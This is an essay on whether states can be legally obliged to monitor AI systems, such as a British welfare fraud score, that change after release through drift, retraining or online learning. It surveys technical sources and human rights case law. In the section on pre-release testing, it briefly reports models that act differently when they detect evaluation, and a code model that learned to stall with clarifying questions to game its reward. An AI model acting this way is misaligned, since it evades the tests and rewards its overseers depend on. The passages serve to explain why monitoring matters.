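# Can states be obliged to monitor AI systems that change after release?

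## How a released AI system changes, and what a duty to monitor it could mean

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves in use, as distinct from testing it before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United States standards agency NIST, counts anything from continuous tracking to occasional data collection as monitoring. States use AI systems in their own work, for instance to screen benefit claims, and regulate the systems that private firms supply to hospitals, employers and the general public. In either role, a state may have good reason to monitor a system after its release. Whether the law can oblige it to do so is a separate question, which depends partly on how a system that passed its tests comes to behave differently later, and whether anyone would notice.

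### A welfare office's fraud score

A welfare office might lend money to new claimants while they wait for their first benefit payment. To catch fraudulent requests before paying out, it could use a model to score each request and send any that score at or above a cut-off to a caseworker.

Britain's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), began using a system of this kind in 2021-22 on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, describes a supervised binary classifier, a model that uses labelled past cases to sort new ones into two groups. The department trained it on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a news report on the National Audit Office's findings, and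 a caseworker reviews every claim the model flags.

DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. At that volume, a change that pushed one more request in a hundred over the cut-off would send about 14,000 extra requests a year to review. An honest claimant sent to review would probably wait longer for money they need, but the consequences can be far worse. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud detection in public benefits, reports that agencies using such algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people around the world, and that bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma followed.

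### How the score can change

Let x be the data about one request, w the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training) and t the cut-off. The model computes a score s = f(w, x), and the request goes to a caseworker if s ≥ t. A test before launch measures how often this rule is right for one set of weights, one cut-off and one sample of claimants, all of which can change after launch.

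With online learning, the weights change while the system is in use. Each time a caseworker clears or confirms a flagged request, the software adjusts them slightly, and nobody issues a new version. The model that scores requests in June differs from the one the office tested in January, but the change did not happen on any single day.

Retraining also gives the model new weights, but as a separate act in which the office gathers newer claims, fits a new model and replaces the old one. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists the usual triggers, such as a calendar date, falling performance, a change in the data supply or somebody's decision. It also places retraining and online learning on one spectrum, since an office that refits its model more and more often on a moving window of recent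 data ends up close to continuous learning.

Retraining is normally meant to improve a system, but it can have side effects. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank note that uses invented but realistic cases, describes an employer that regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift the model's performance between demographic groups. DWP treats retraining as routine maintenance. The fairness assessment in its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found "minimal concerns of discrimination", but the department said it would still retrain the model because fitting the fraud risks more closely could reduce inconsistencies in the disparities it had measured.

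If an office buys its scorer, the weights may change without the office doing anything. In one of CERRE's cases, a vendor has built its product on another company's general-purpose model and replaces that model with a newer version, which significantly affects the product's accuracy. (DWP's record lists no outside supplier, so the department would have to make such a change itself.) The cut-off can change too. An official may lower t because the fraud team has spare capacity, and a claimant whose score has not changed then goes to review. CERRE points out that a customer can often do this through a configuration screen, and that the risk profile may then shift even though nobody has altered the code or training data.

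Suppose next that the office replaces the scorer with an agent, a program built on a language model that plans its own steps and calls on other software. Its behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts learning after release by where the change is stored: in the current session, in an external store that the system writes to and later reads from, or in the model's parameters. The paper treats the system's output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the request and z is the internal state left by past experience. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same request always produces the same distribution of outputs. An agent that keeps notes on last month's fraud ring has a changing z, and two copies working for different caseworkers may come to treat the same claimant differently.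 New tools have a similar effect, because an agent that gains access to bank records can act on facts it could not reach before. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read the words "adaptiveness after deployment" in the EU's legal definition of an AI system as covering this sort of accumulated memory.

Stored memory is easier to repair than changed weights. An operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains.

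Drift can occur without any change to the software's weights or cut-off, because the claimants change. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome stays the same. For example, a factory closes and the office sees many more applicants in their fifties than the training data contained. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, as when fraudsters abandon the pattern that the model picked up and honest people begin to show it. The office can often spot covariate shift by comparing this month's applicants with the old data. Detecting concept drift typically requires labelled outcomes, which are expensive to collect, and a fraud team mostly learns the truth about the requests it chose to investigate. The system may also cause the drift. In *Position*, a conference paper on reinforcement learning (training by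 reward), Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users like. A fraud score could cause drift in a similar way if fraudsters work out what raises it.

Finally, a change to one system may cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one model estimates the risk of surgery and sends its estimate to a ward alarm, which uses tighter thresholds for high-risk patients. The risk model's provider recalibrates it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives scores outside the range for which its own maker validated it, and it may perform worse although no one has changed it. Similarly, if a welfare office relies on another agency for earnings data or identity checks, a change in that agency's system could alter the result of a claim even when the claimant's circumstances are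 the same.

The kind of legal duty that would work depends largely on whether somebody decided to make the change on a known date. A rule that required operators to report changes could catch retraining, a supplier's swap or a new cut-off, because each involves such a decision. The rule would miss drift entirely, and would catch an upstream change only if the people who made it knew who depended on their system. To detect drift, upstream changes and the effects of continuous learning, someone has to keep measuring results.

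### Same system, different use

Everything described so far is a shift in behaviour, meaning a change after release in what an AI system outputs or does for the same kind of input, or in how well it does it for some group of people. Drift is the second kind of change. Each request gets the score it would have had before, but that score is now less accurate for some claimants.

A change of purpose is something else. Here people take a released system and use it for something other than what its makers or users assessed it for, and its behaviour may not alter in the least. The welfare office might start refusing advances automatically above the cut-off, without a caseworker, or apply the advances score to housing claims. The model would return exactly the numbers it always had. (DWP did not do this. It piloted similar models for housing, self-employment, capital and people living together.)

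Changes to a system and changes in its use often occur together, and EU law can require a new assessment for either. In another of CERRE's cases, an employer takes a tool assessed for ranking outside applicants and uses it to decide promotions among its own staff, feeding it attendance records and adding video analysis. Other cases are less clear, such as a general-purpose assistant that a company licenses for everyone and that the personnel department gradually starts using to compare candidates. Testing the assistant's outputs would not reveal this change. A monitor would have to look at how staff use it, which is a different and more intrusive job.

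### What mostly happens in 2026

As of autumn 2026, most released systems still change through retraining, updates and altered settings, and relatively few through online learning. In late October, two Google researchers presenting a continual learning method in Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed. Others who want to change this practice describe it similarly. *SoftModel* (2026), which proposes a network that grows in service, assumes that a neural model's weights are almost always held constant after training. Behdin and colleagues, who argue that systems trained by reward should never stop learning, concede that most do stop, until their performance degrades and someone retrains them.

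There are exceptions, some of them large. Behdin and colleagues describe two. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers to riders update itself from live results. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handled over 400 million requests a day, took an hour and a half to two hours to go from one version to the next. Cursor's developers later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released a new version as often as every five hours. Strictly speaking, this is retraining on a very short cycle rather than continuous learning, because each version goes through a set of tests before release, but the distinction would make little practical difference to a regulator used to annual updates.

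Online learning has spread slowly partly because of problems with assurance. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of letting a model learn in use is the loss of certification, since every benchmark report, safety review and outside sign-off refers to one particular set of weights. Models also tend to lose old abilities as they acquire new ones. Work on these problems is moving quickly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a November paper in which a language model was given a damaged version of itself and repaired the fault by adjusting its own weights.

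Systems with fixed weights, however, also change after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that memory features are already in wide use, and drift affects every system. A law that covered only self-learning systems would miss most of the changes that could affect a benefit claimant this year.

### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

Even a system that never changes can behave in ways its testers did not expect. Rao and colleagues observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that many AI systems give different answers to the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently at other times. The last two points apply mainly to generative systems and barely to a simple fraud classifier, which always returns the same score for the same data.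 The classifier is more vulnerable to drift, because it was tested on last year's claimants and this year's may differ.

Once a system changes, its earlier test results describe a previous version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a safety institute that examines model M and writes a report on it, while users go on to meet M′ and then M″. Testing each new version before release is a sound response to ordinary updates and to retraining, but the experience with Composer suggests that it can miss problems. Jackson and colleagues tested every version, yet at one stage the model had learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the training scheme never penalised it for code it did not write. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

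Retesting after every change does not work for systems that learn continuously. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. They propose exploring in a sandbox, before the system is used, how its behaviour might develop, and then forecasting how it will develop in use. They also warn that an automatic alarm calibrated on the released version may miss faults that emerge later, because its calibration rests on the assumption that the system has not changed.

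### What a state might owe

A duty to monitor could mean several things, depending partly on whom the state owes it to. If the state owes it to individual claimants, a person whom the fraud score wrongly flagged could go to court and complain that nobody was monitoring the system. If the state owes it to the public, auditors and parliaments enforce it. The DWP model has drawn this kind of public scrutiny. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, calling on departments to be open about their use of machine learning. Such criticism may well improve the system, but by itself it does not give claimants a remedy. A state might also owe the duty to other states under a treaty, or to EU institutions.

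The duty could concern result or effort. Under a duty of result, the state would be in breach whenever a harmful shift went undetected, however careful the office had been. That seems too strict, because the evidence is noisy and anyone rarely learns whether an unflagged request should have been flagged. The usual alternative is due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps against harm that the state knew or ought to have known about, which courts judge by the effort made. The words "ought to have known" matter because an office that never breaks down its error rates by age will not know if its model treats older claimants worse. If only actual knowledge counted, the office would face less legal risk by not checking. The "ought to have known" standard therefore implies a duty to check, but it does not specify how thoroughly or how often.

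Monitoring can be first-hand or supervised. In first-hand monitoring, a state body collects and analyses evidence of how a system behaves. DWP did this when, as UKAuthority reported, it ran a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. In supervised monitoring, the provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service) or the deployer (whoever uses it in their own work) does the measuring, and a state body requires, checks and enforces it.

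Supervision is cheaper for the state, and a provider generally knows its own model better than any inspector could. But it leaves the state dependent on what firms choose to measure and report. Rao and colleagues found in their workshops that competitive pressure works against careful monitoring, and that providers and deployers each hold only part of the information. First-hand monitoring avoids some of this dependence but is difficult because there are so many systems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites an inventory in which United States federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". The inventory does not include private systems.

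Human rights law, one possible source of a duty to monitor, commonly distinguishes a state's duties to respect rights (not to violate them itself), to protect them (against violation by others, such as private firms) and to fulfil them (by building the institutions and services that put them into effect). The duty to respect applies to the welfare office's own score, and the duty to protect applies to a private employer's hiring tool. Hiring inspectors who can examine either system arguably falls under the duty to fulfil.

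Any law that appears to oblige a state to monitor therefore raises three questions. The first is who must monitor, which could be the office that runs the model, the firm that built it or a regulator overseeing both. The second is what triggers action. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for public bodies, under which an update that amounts to amending the rule a system applies would require a new legal process. That would suit a retrained fraud model or perhaps a lowered cut-off, but drift involves no update, so a law intended to cover it needs some measured level of error at which the office has to act. The third is who can enforce the duty. A claimant whose advance arrives three weeks late will rarely know that a model scored the request, let alone that the model had changed since the office tested it.

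## The human rights argument: the 2026 United Nations report and European case law

A claimant who suspects that a fraud score treated them unfairly may find no statute that requires anyone to monitor it, but human rights treaties bind the state whatever technology it uses. The general treaties do not mention monitoring either, so anyone who wants to find the duty there has to argue for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

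1. A state must protect people's rights against harm by private parties as well as by its own officials.
2. This duty covers risks that the state knows about or ought to know about.
3. States know, or ought to know, that AI systems change after release in ways that can harm people's rights.
4. Where a system may change in this way, a single check before release is not reasonable care.

If all four are true, the state must monitor such systems or make somebody else do so.

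Most of the relevant judgments come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides complaints against member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life (Article 2) and private and family life (Article 8). The leading cases concern a gunman, a rubbish tip, asbestos, climate change and toxic waste. None concerns software, so the human rights argument depends on analogy. In June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights applied similar reasoning directly to AI.

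### The High Commissioner's report

The report resulted from the UN Human Rights Council's resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), which passed without a vote. The High Commissioner's office published the report as A/HRC/62/33 on 18 June 2026, according to *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a summary of the recommendations by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

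The High Commissioner regards due diligence for AI as an existing duty applied to a new subject. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a commentary from the University of Valladolid, García Salamanca traces this reasoning to two classic disputes between states. The Trail Smelter arbitration concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farmland in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn of mines that it knew, or must have known, were in its waters. The High Commissioner argues that governments are now in a similar position, because published evidence of algorithmic bias and automated errors means they can no longer credibly plead ignorance.

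According to the report, states cannot treat the assessment of AI risks as a one-off exercise, as the civil society project CADE explains in *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. A second CADE summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* (OHCHR is the High Commissioner's office), lists impact assessments, independent audits and real-world monitoring among the recommendations. These should look for errors, discriminatory outcomes and violations of privacy. The High Commissioner also wants ongoing monitoring when governments buy AI from private firms.

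García Salamanca describes four functions of due diligence. States should prevent harm by identifying risks, chiefly through human rights impact assessments across a system's life. They should regulate businesses through a mix of binding and voluntary measures. They should provide accountability and effective remedies, which trade secrecy and non-binding complaint procedures often obstruct. Finally, they should let the public participate, and they should cooperate with other states so that firms cannot move to the country with the weakest rules. Monitoring serves several of these functions at once. For example, when a regulator orders an independent audit of a hiring tool, it supervises the firm, and the audit may also give a rejected applicant evidence for a claim.

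The High Commissioner relies heavily on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' advisory opinion of May 2025 on the climate emergency for the content of the standard. The court set out a standard of "enhanced due diligence", which combines forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science with independent monitoring, transparency and access to a remedy. The High Commissioner applies the same requirements to AI, which is open to question. The opinion concerns the obligations of states in the Americas, and it is advisory even for them. Governments also have decades of shared climate measurements, whereas the firm that sells an AI system often holds the evidence about it. That difference may well be a reason to demand more monitoring of AI, but this reason does not come from the climate opinion.

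The report's precautionary argument goes further than monitoring. Where a state cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of AI in policing, border control, welfare or military use, due diligence may require it not to deploy the system. The idea has a precedent in a 2021 UN appeal, covered in Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*. García Salamanca concludes that the state would effectively have to prove a system safe, rather than the people affected having to prove harm. On that reading, a welfare office would have to stop using a retrained score if it could not tell whether the score had become less fair.

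The report does not bind states by itself. The High Commissioner can interpret treaties but cannot add to them, and the Council's request for the report does not make it law. García Salamanca observes that the report proposes no binding compliance mechanism and ends by offering governments the office's advice. A national judge might cite it as a careful reading of existing obligations, but would need a treaty, a constitution or a statute to order a ministry to monitor its model.

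### Harm by private parties

It is well settled in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights that states must protect people against harm by private parties. One of the main cases, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned a methane explosion on 28 April 1993 at a municipal rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul, which killed nine relatives of a man who lived beside it. The Court held that the duty to safeguard life applies to "any activity, whether public or not" that may endanger it, and particularly to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court applied the duty to waste that criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned in Campania, mostly on private land and outside any regulation.

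The Council of Europe applies this reasoning to AI in the chapter *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC* of its handbook on human rights and AI. It takes the view that states must protect people against violations by companies through compulsory due diligence, effective regulation and oversight across the life of an AI system. It suggests that a state could be in breach if it fails to deal with algorithmic bias or opaque automated decisions. The handbook is not binding, and its test of whether a government did enough comes from judgments about a steelworks, a waste-treatment plant and a chemical factory.

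Applying these cases to software is a considerable leap, because a faulty fraud score usually delays a payment rather than killing people as an explosion does. However, the European Court of Human Rights has also protected people against harm short of death. *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) concerned men who had worked with asbestos in a state-owned ship repair yard. One had died of a cancer associated with asbestos, so his family's complaint fell under Article 2. Most of the others had damaged lungs but no life-threatening disease. The Court examined their complaints under Article 8 and held that the two articles require the same practical measures. Malta lost under both, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database.

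A late benefit payment is very different from lung disease. A welfare claimant would have to show that a false accusation or weeks without money had seriously affected their private life, or that the score discriminated against them in the enjoyment of a Convention right. The cases on dangerous activities give only loose guidance on either point. They seem closer to a model that estimates the risk of surgery, although the Court has been cautious about medicine. In 2017 its Grand Chamber, the larger panel that hears the most important cases, ruled on the death of a man who had caught an infection in hospital. Stoyanova (2020), in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, explains that the judges limited the state's duty in ordinary medical negligence to setting up adequate regulation. They made exceptions only for patients who could not get life-saving emergency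 treatment, either because somebody knowingly denied it or because of a systemic failure that the authorities knew or ought to have known about. A patient whose risk a drifting model had estimated wrongly would therefore do better to challenge the rules on medical AI than the individual error.

In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) warns more generally against overloading rights that states created for other purposes, and against leaving courts to extend them. The warning is fair, but asbestos resembles AI in one respect that matters for monitoring. The danger was not visible on any single day at the shipyard. Researchers found it by comparing illness across many workers, and a welfare office likewise discovers a bias against older claimants only by comparing many decisions.

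### What a state ought to know

The European Court of Human Rights set out its standard test of what a state knew or should have known in *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998). A man named Paget-Lewis had attacked the Osman family with a gun after a series of warning signs, and the family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop him, for instance by searching his home. The Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes. If so, they had to take whatever reasonable measures lay within their powers. The Court rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count. But it also refused to impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police, who must set priorities and respect the rights of suspects, and it found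 no violation.

If *Osman* provided the only test, the argument for monitoring AI would probably fail, because a drifting fraud score threatens no particular person until it has already misjudged them. The required risk is also high. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, a senior English judge, describing the risk in *Osman* as "a very high degree of risk".

Stoyanova shows that the Court applies two duties. The *Osman* test governs protective measures for a particular person. The state also has a permanent duty to provide general protection through laws and administration, which applies if the authorities knew or ought to have known of a general problem, even if nobody could identify the victim in advance. The Court relied on this distinction to decide *Mastromatteo*, a 2002 Italian case in which prisoners on leave had killed a passer-by. The authorities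 could not have known that this man was in danger, so the Court asked whether the leave scheme protected society well enough. It found that the scheme did, partly because Italy produced statistics showing that prisoners under the scheme committed very few crimes.

The analogy with a fraud score is fairly close. In both cases a state accepts that a scheme will sometimes go wrong and defends it by citing its error rate, which requires somebody to have measured that rate. The British welfare ministry could at least cite its weekly fairness analysis.

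An office that never compares its error rates by age is in a weaker position. Whether it ought to have known that its model had come to treat older claimants worse depends on the test applied. Stoyanova distinguishes three tests and finds that the Court has not clearly chosen between them. If the test is what the office actually knew, it is not at fault. If the test is what science could foresee, it may well be at fault, since researchers have long described how models degrade. The third test is what the office would have known if it had done its job, but that depends on whether checking was part of its job, which is the point in dispute.

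The asbestos case supports the scientific standard. Malta argued that the dangers had become widely known internationally only in the late 1970s and that it had passed protective laws from 1987 onwards. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the Court looked at the research available at the time and concluded that the government knew or ought to have known of the dangers from the 1970s.

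In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy pointed out that nobody had proved a link between the waste and any particular applicant's illness. The Court replied that this uncertainty could not cancel the duty to protect, because investigating and assessing the risk is one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise, a state could fail to investigate and then rely on that failure to deny that it had any duty. The same reasoning could count against a welfare office that has never looked at its error rates.

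But Italy had received many specific warnings. Criminal investigations into the dumping began in the early 1990s. A parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996, and scientific studies followed in 2004 and 2005. In 2011 the US Navy took precautions for its staff living in the area. A general finding that AI models drift is much weaker evidence about any one model. It may support a general duty to regulate and look for problems, but a duty to intervene in a particular system would require more specific evidence, such as complaints from older claimants or a first analysis that found a disparity.

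This also limits how far the Strasbourg cases support the High Commissioner's precautionary argument. Stoyanova wrote in 2020 that positive obligations are based on prevention, which deals with risks the state knows or should know about, and not on precaution, which deals with risks science has yet to establish. The Court has since referred to "a precautionary approach" in *Cannavacciuolo*, citing *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide. But the general danger in Campania was known, and only its effect on each resident was uncertain. The judgment supports a duty to find out more about a known kind of risk, but it does not show that a state must switch off every system whose risks it cannot measure.

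The Court also does not judge with hindsight. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), a case divers brought over damage to their health, it considered what the authorities could have known at the time and accepted that research into the matter was costly, complex and slow. The same reasoning would help a state that failed to foresee a fault nobody had yet described, perhaps in a new kind of AI agent, but it would help little with faults caused by retraining or drift.

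### From one check to continuing checks

The UN report adds little to the evidence that AI systems change after release, which comes mainly from engineers and from the agencies that use the systems. In García Salamanca's account, the High Commissioner singles out four features of AI: opacity, the speed and scale at which errors spread, dependence on personal data, and long supply chains across several countries. All four make harm harder to notice, but none is a change in the system after release. An opaque model, for example, can behave the same way for years. The case for repeated checks therefore also needs the technical evidence, which is strong for systems that people retrain, update or use on a changing population.

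*Öneryıldız* offers the most direct support for the view that a single check is not reasonable care. For dangerous activities, the Court requires regulations that govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and that include procedures for finding shortcomings and errors. A state that examined an activity once, when it began, would have covered only licensing and setting up.

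The tip had opened in the early 1970s in breach of technical standards. An expert report of May 1991 warned that methane could explode, and several councils tried to have the report set aside. The tip went on operating as before while the risk grew for two more years, much as drift can build up in an AI system after release. The Court criticised the lack of any "coherent supervisory system" that would have pushed those responsible to act.

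Stoyanova finds a broader expectation in the case law that states will continuously monitor inherently dangerous activities. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court considered regular updating "especially significant" because people were still discovering new dumps and reporting fires years after Italy had begun to map the contaminated land. That reason applies to anything that changes. The Court told Italy to provide for continuous updating of the affected areas. In the climate case *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It also required states to act in good time and to keep their emission targets up to date with the best available evidence.

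German constitutional law offers a national parallel. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether parliament could permit fast breeder reactors under a general statute on atomic energy. One such reactor was then under construction at Kalkar. The court upheld the statute and held that citizens must accept a residual risk that nobody can rule out. But it added that the constitution may oblige the legislature to review its decision if developments it could not foresee cast serious doubt on the basis for that decision. The court also approved of the statute tying each licence to the current state of science and technology, because protection would then keep pace with knowledge.

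The Kalkar duty falls on parliament and concerns the law, so it would require parliament to reconsider the rules on welfare algorithms from time to time, not to measure one score every week. It is also hard to enforce. In a 1981 decision on aircraft noise, the same court said it would find a breach only if a rule had evidently become untenable and the legislature had still done nothing or taken plainly inadequate steps.

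The clearest treaty language on AI is in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks. Those measures must apply repeatedly throughout a system's life and include monitoring for risks and adverse effects on human rights. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and after any significant modification. Article 16 comes close to stating the human rights argument's conclusion as a rule, and it can also cover drift because it lists monitoring separately from repeat testing.

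However, the convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that do. It applies fully to public authorities and to private parties acting for them, but for other private firms each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Commenting on a UN expert group's work in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells describes this discretion and the convention's significant exemptions as a challenge for anyone who relies on the treaty.

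The claim about reasonable care seems right for some systems but too broad for others. If a council uses a language model to suggest headings for its newsletter, one check may be enough, because staff will see a bad heading and change it. The claim is much stronger where a change in the system's behaviour could do serious harm and the people affected could not easily notice it, as with a fraud score or a model that ranks patients for surgery.

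### How much the state may decide for itself

A state that must keep monitoring AI systems may still choose how to do so. The Court calls this freedom the margin of appreciation, and it is wide in technically difficult fields. A government could meet its duty through first-hand monitoring, supervised monitoring or a combination of the two. Even if it fails to use a method its own law provides for, it may still comply by using another. This freedom makes it very hard to derive a particular monitoring frequency or alarm threshold from the Convention.

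A state's margin of appreciation does not excuse doing very little. In *Öneryıldız* the Court accepted that it should not choose Istanbul's waste policy, but found that a gas-extraction system would have been effective without diverting excessive resources. In *Brincat*, Malta relied on its legislation, the masks it gave workers and extra pay for handling asbestos, and the Court rejected all three defences, according to the blog Strasbourg Observers. MaltaToday's *Government left shipyard workers to face asbestos risk since 1970s* reports the Court's finding that, despite its room for choice, the government had not adequately protected or informed the workers through laws or practical measures. By the same reasoning, a ministry that already holds outcome data and could compare error rates cheaply would struggle to defend a decision not to do so.

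The Council of Europe's handbook adds that the margin narrows as the threat to a right becomes more serious, and could be significantly limited for AI systems that pose serious risks. It also cites a Ukrainian pollution case for the principle that a state must use "detailed and rigorous data" to justify a situation in which some individuals bear a heavy burden for the rest of the community. Honest claimants who wait weeks so that a model can catch fraudsters arguably bear such a burden. If a court accepted the comparison, the ministry would need current figures as well as those from the original test.

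*Cannavacciuolo* shows how closely the Court will examine monitoring when it suspects a lack of diligence. Italy's main programme, which dated from 2013, tested only agricultural land and the water used to irrigate it. By 2021 the authorities had not begun testing some of the plots. Other projects covered air and water elsewhere, but the Court could not establish how they fitted together or whether anyone had finished them. A 2013 law required municipalities to keep registers of affected sites, but by 2019 the government could name only seven that had done so. The Court concluded that the response had not been systematic, coordinated or comprehensive. Heri (2025) sees the judgment as adding due diligence obligations to the right to life.

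The Court called for an independent monitoring mechanism, according to its notice *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025). The mechanism is meant to check whether Italy carries out its clean-up strategy on time and with what effect, not to measure pollution. It must include people with no ties to the state, such as representatives of civil society, and it should publish its findings. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to put the measures in place. The Council of Europe's *‘Terra dei Fuochi’ pollution case* reports that the Committee of Ministers, which supervises the execution of judgments, has since welcomed Italy's adoption of a strategy. The Court called for the mechanism because of Italy's long record of delay, so the judgment does not show that every state needs such a body for every risk. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an outside panel that checked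 whether a ministry had run its promised fairness analyses and acted on them.

### Who could bring a claim

General protection may not require the authorities to know the victim in advance, but the Convention does not allow people to complain about a bad policy on behalf of the public. Stoyanova explains that an applicant who challenges a general failure must also show that it contributed to their own harm. Proving only that the state had no system for monitoring welfare algorithms would not be enough.

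*Cannavacciuolo* eases this requirement somewhat. The Court accepted claims from applicants who had lived for a considerable time in municipalities that the authorities had listed as affected, without requiring proof that the waste had caused a particular illness. Applicants from outside the listed area lost their claims on that ground. For an AI system, the corresponding group might be everyone whom a faulty version scored between two dates. Establishing membership would require records of which version scored whom and when it began to fail, which may not exist if nobody monitored the system. The Court has sometimes been flexible about proof where only the state holds the relevant information, which could help a claimant who at least knows that a model was involved.

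Organisations could in principle collect the evidence that individuals lack. In the Swiss climate case, the Court let an association bring a complaint on behalf of people threatened by climate change. In *Cannavacciuolo*, an Italian pollution case, it refused by six votes to one to extend this to associations, because it had relaxed the rule specifically for climate change. A group representing benefit claimants would therefore probably have no standing in Strasbourg to complain that a fraud score was harming its members. Shany considers enforcement through individual victims largely ineffective for many AI harms, because these harms are dispersed and hard to see. Judge Krenc, who agreed with the outcome in *Cannavacciuolo*, questioned the distinction between climate and pollution, and noted that national laws increasingly let associations sue over the environment.

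## Forbidding self-learning instead of monitoring it: the passenger data ruling

Associations that have no standing before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can sometimes sue in national courts. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian non-profit organisation, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law under which the state screens air passengers. The Belgian court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law. The CJEU's judgment of June 2022, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), deals with software that changes in use and forbids one kind of change altogether.

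### How the screening works

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It holds names, itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage information and general remarks. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) also lists the seat, frequent flyer status and requests for special meals or health assistance. Airlines create these files for business reasons, but the CJEU observed that the data, taken together, can reveal a person's travel habits, relationships, finances and state of health.

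The EU's PNR Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send the records for every flight between the EU and a non-EU country to a national Passenger Information Unit, which may use them only against terrorism and serious crime. Before a flight arrives or departs, the unit's software can compare each record with databases of wanted people and objects, and can also check it against "pre-determined criteria". Janneke Gerards's blog post *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who bought a ticket at the last moment, in cash, for a route that drug traffickers often use. An officer reviews each hit, and the unit may pass on only those the officer confirms.

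In 2018 and 2019, officers found that the software had wrongly identified at least five out of every six people it flagged. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) attributes such error rates to the rarity of offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers. In an invented example, 100 million passengers include 1,000 offenders, and a rule catches 90% of the offenders while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people. If the rate of wrong flags then rises to 0.2%, a small change by most standards, the rule flags about 100,000 more innocent people.

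### What the court ruled out, and why

The Directive does not specify how a unit should set its criteria. Thönnes (2021) noted before the ruling that researchers and policy papers generally expected self-learning algorithms to produce them. The CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change how they assess passengers, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review". If the screening worked like the welfare score, the software would not be allowed to change the weights, the cut-off or the formula that combines them on its own.

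The court's reasoning starts from the opacity of AI technology, which might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a particular hit. Without knowing the reason for a hit, an officer cannot properly judge whether it is well founded, and a supervisor cannot check whether it is lawful. The passenger is in an even worse position, because a suspicion that nobody can explain is difficult to challenge, even though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective judicial remedy.

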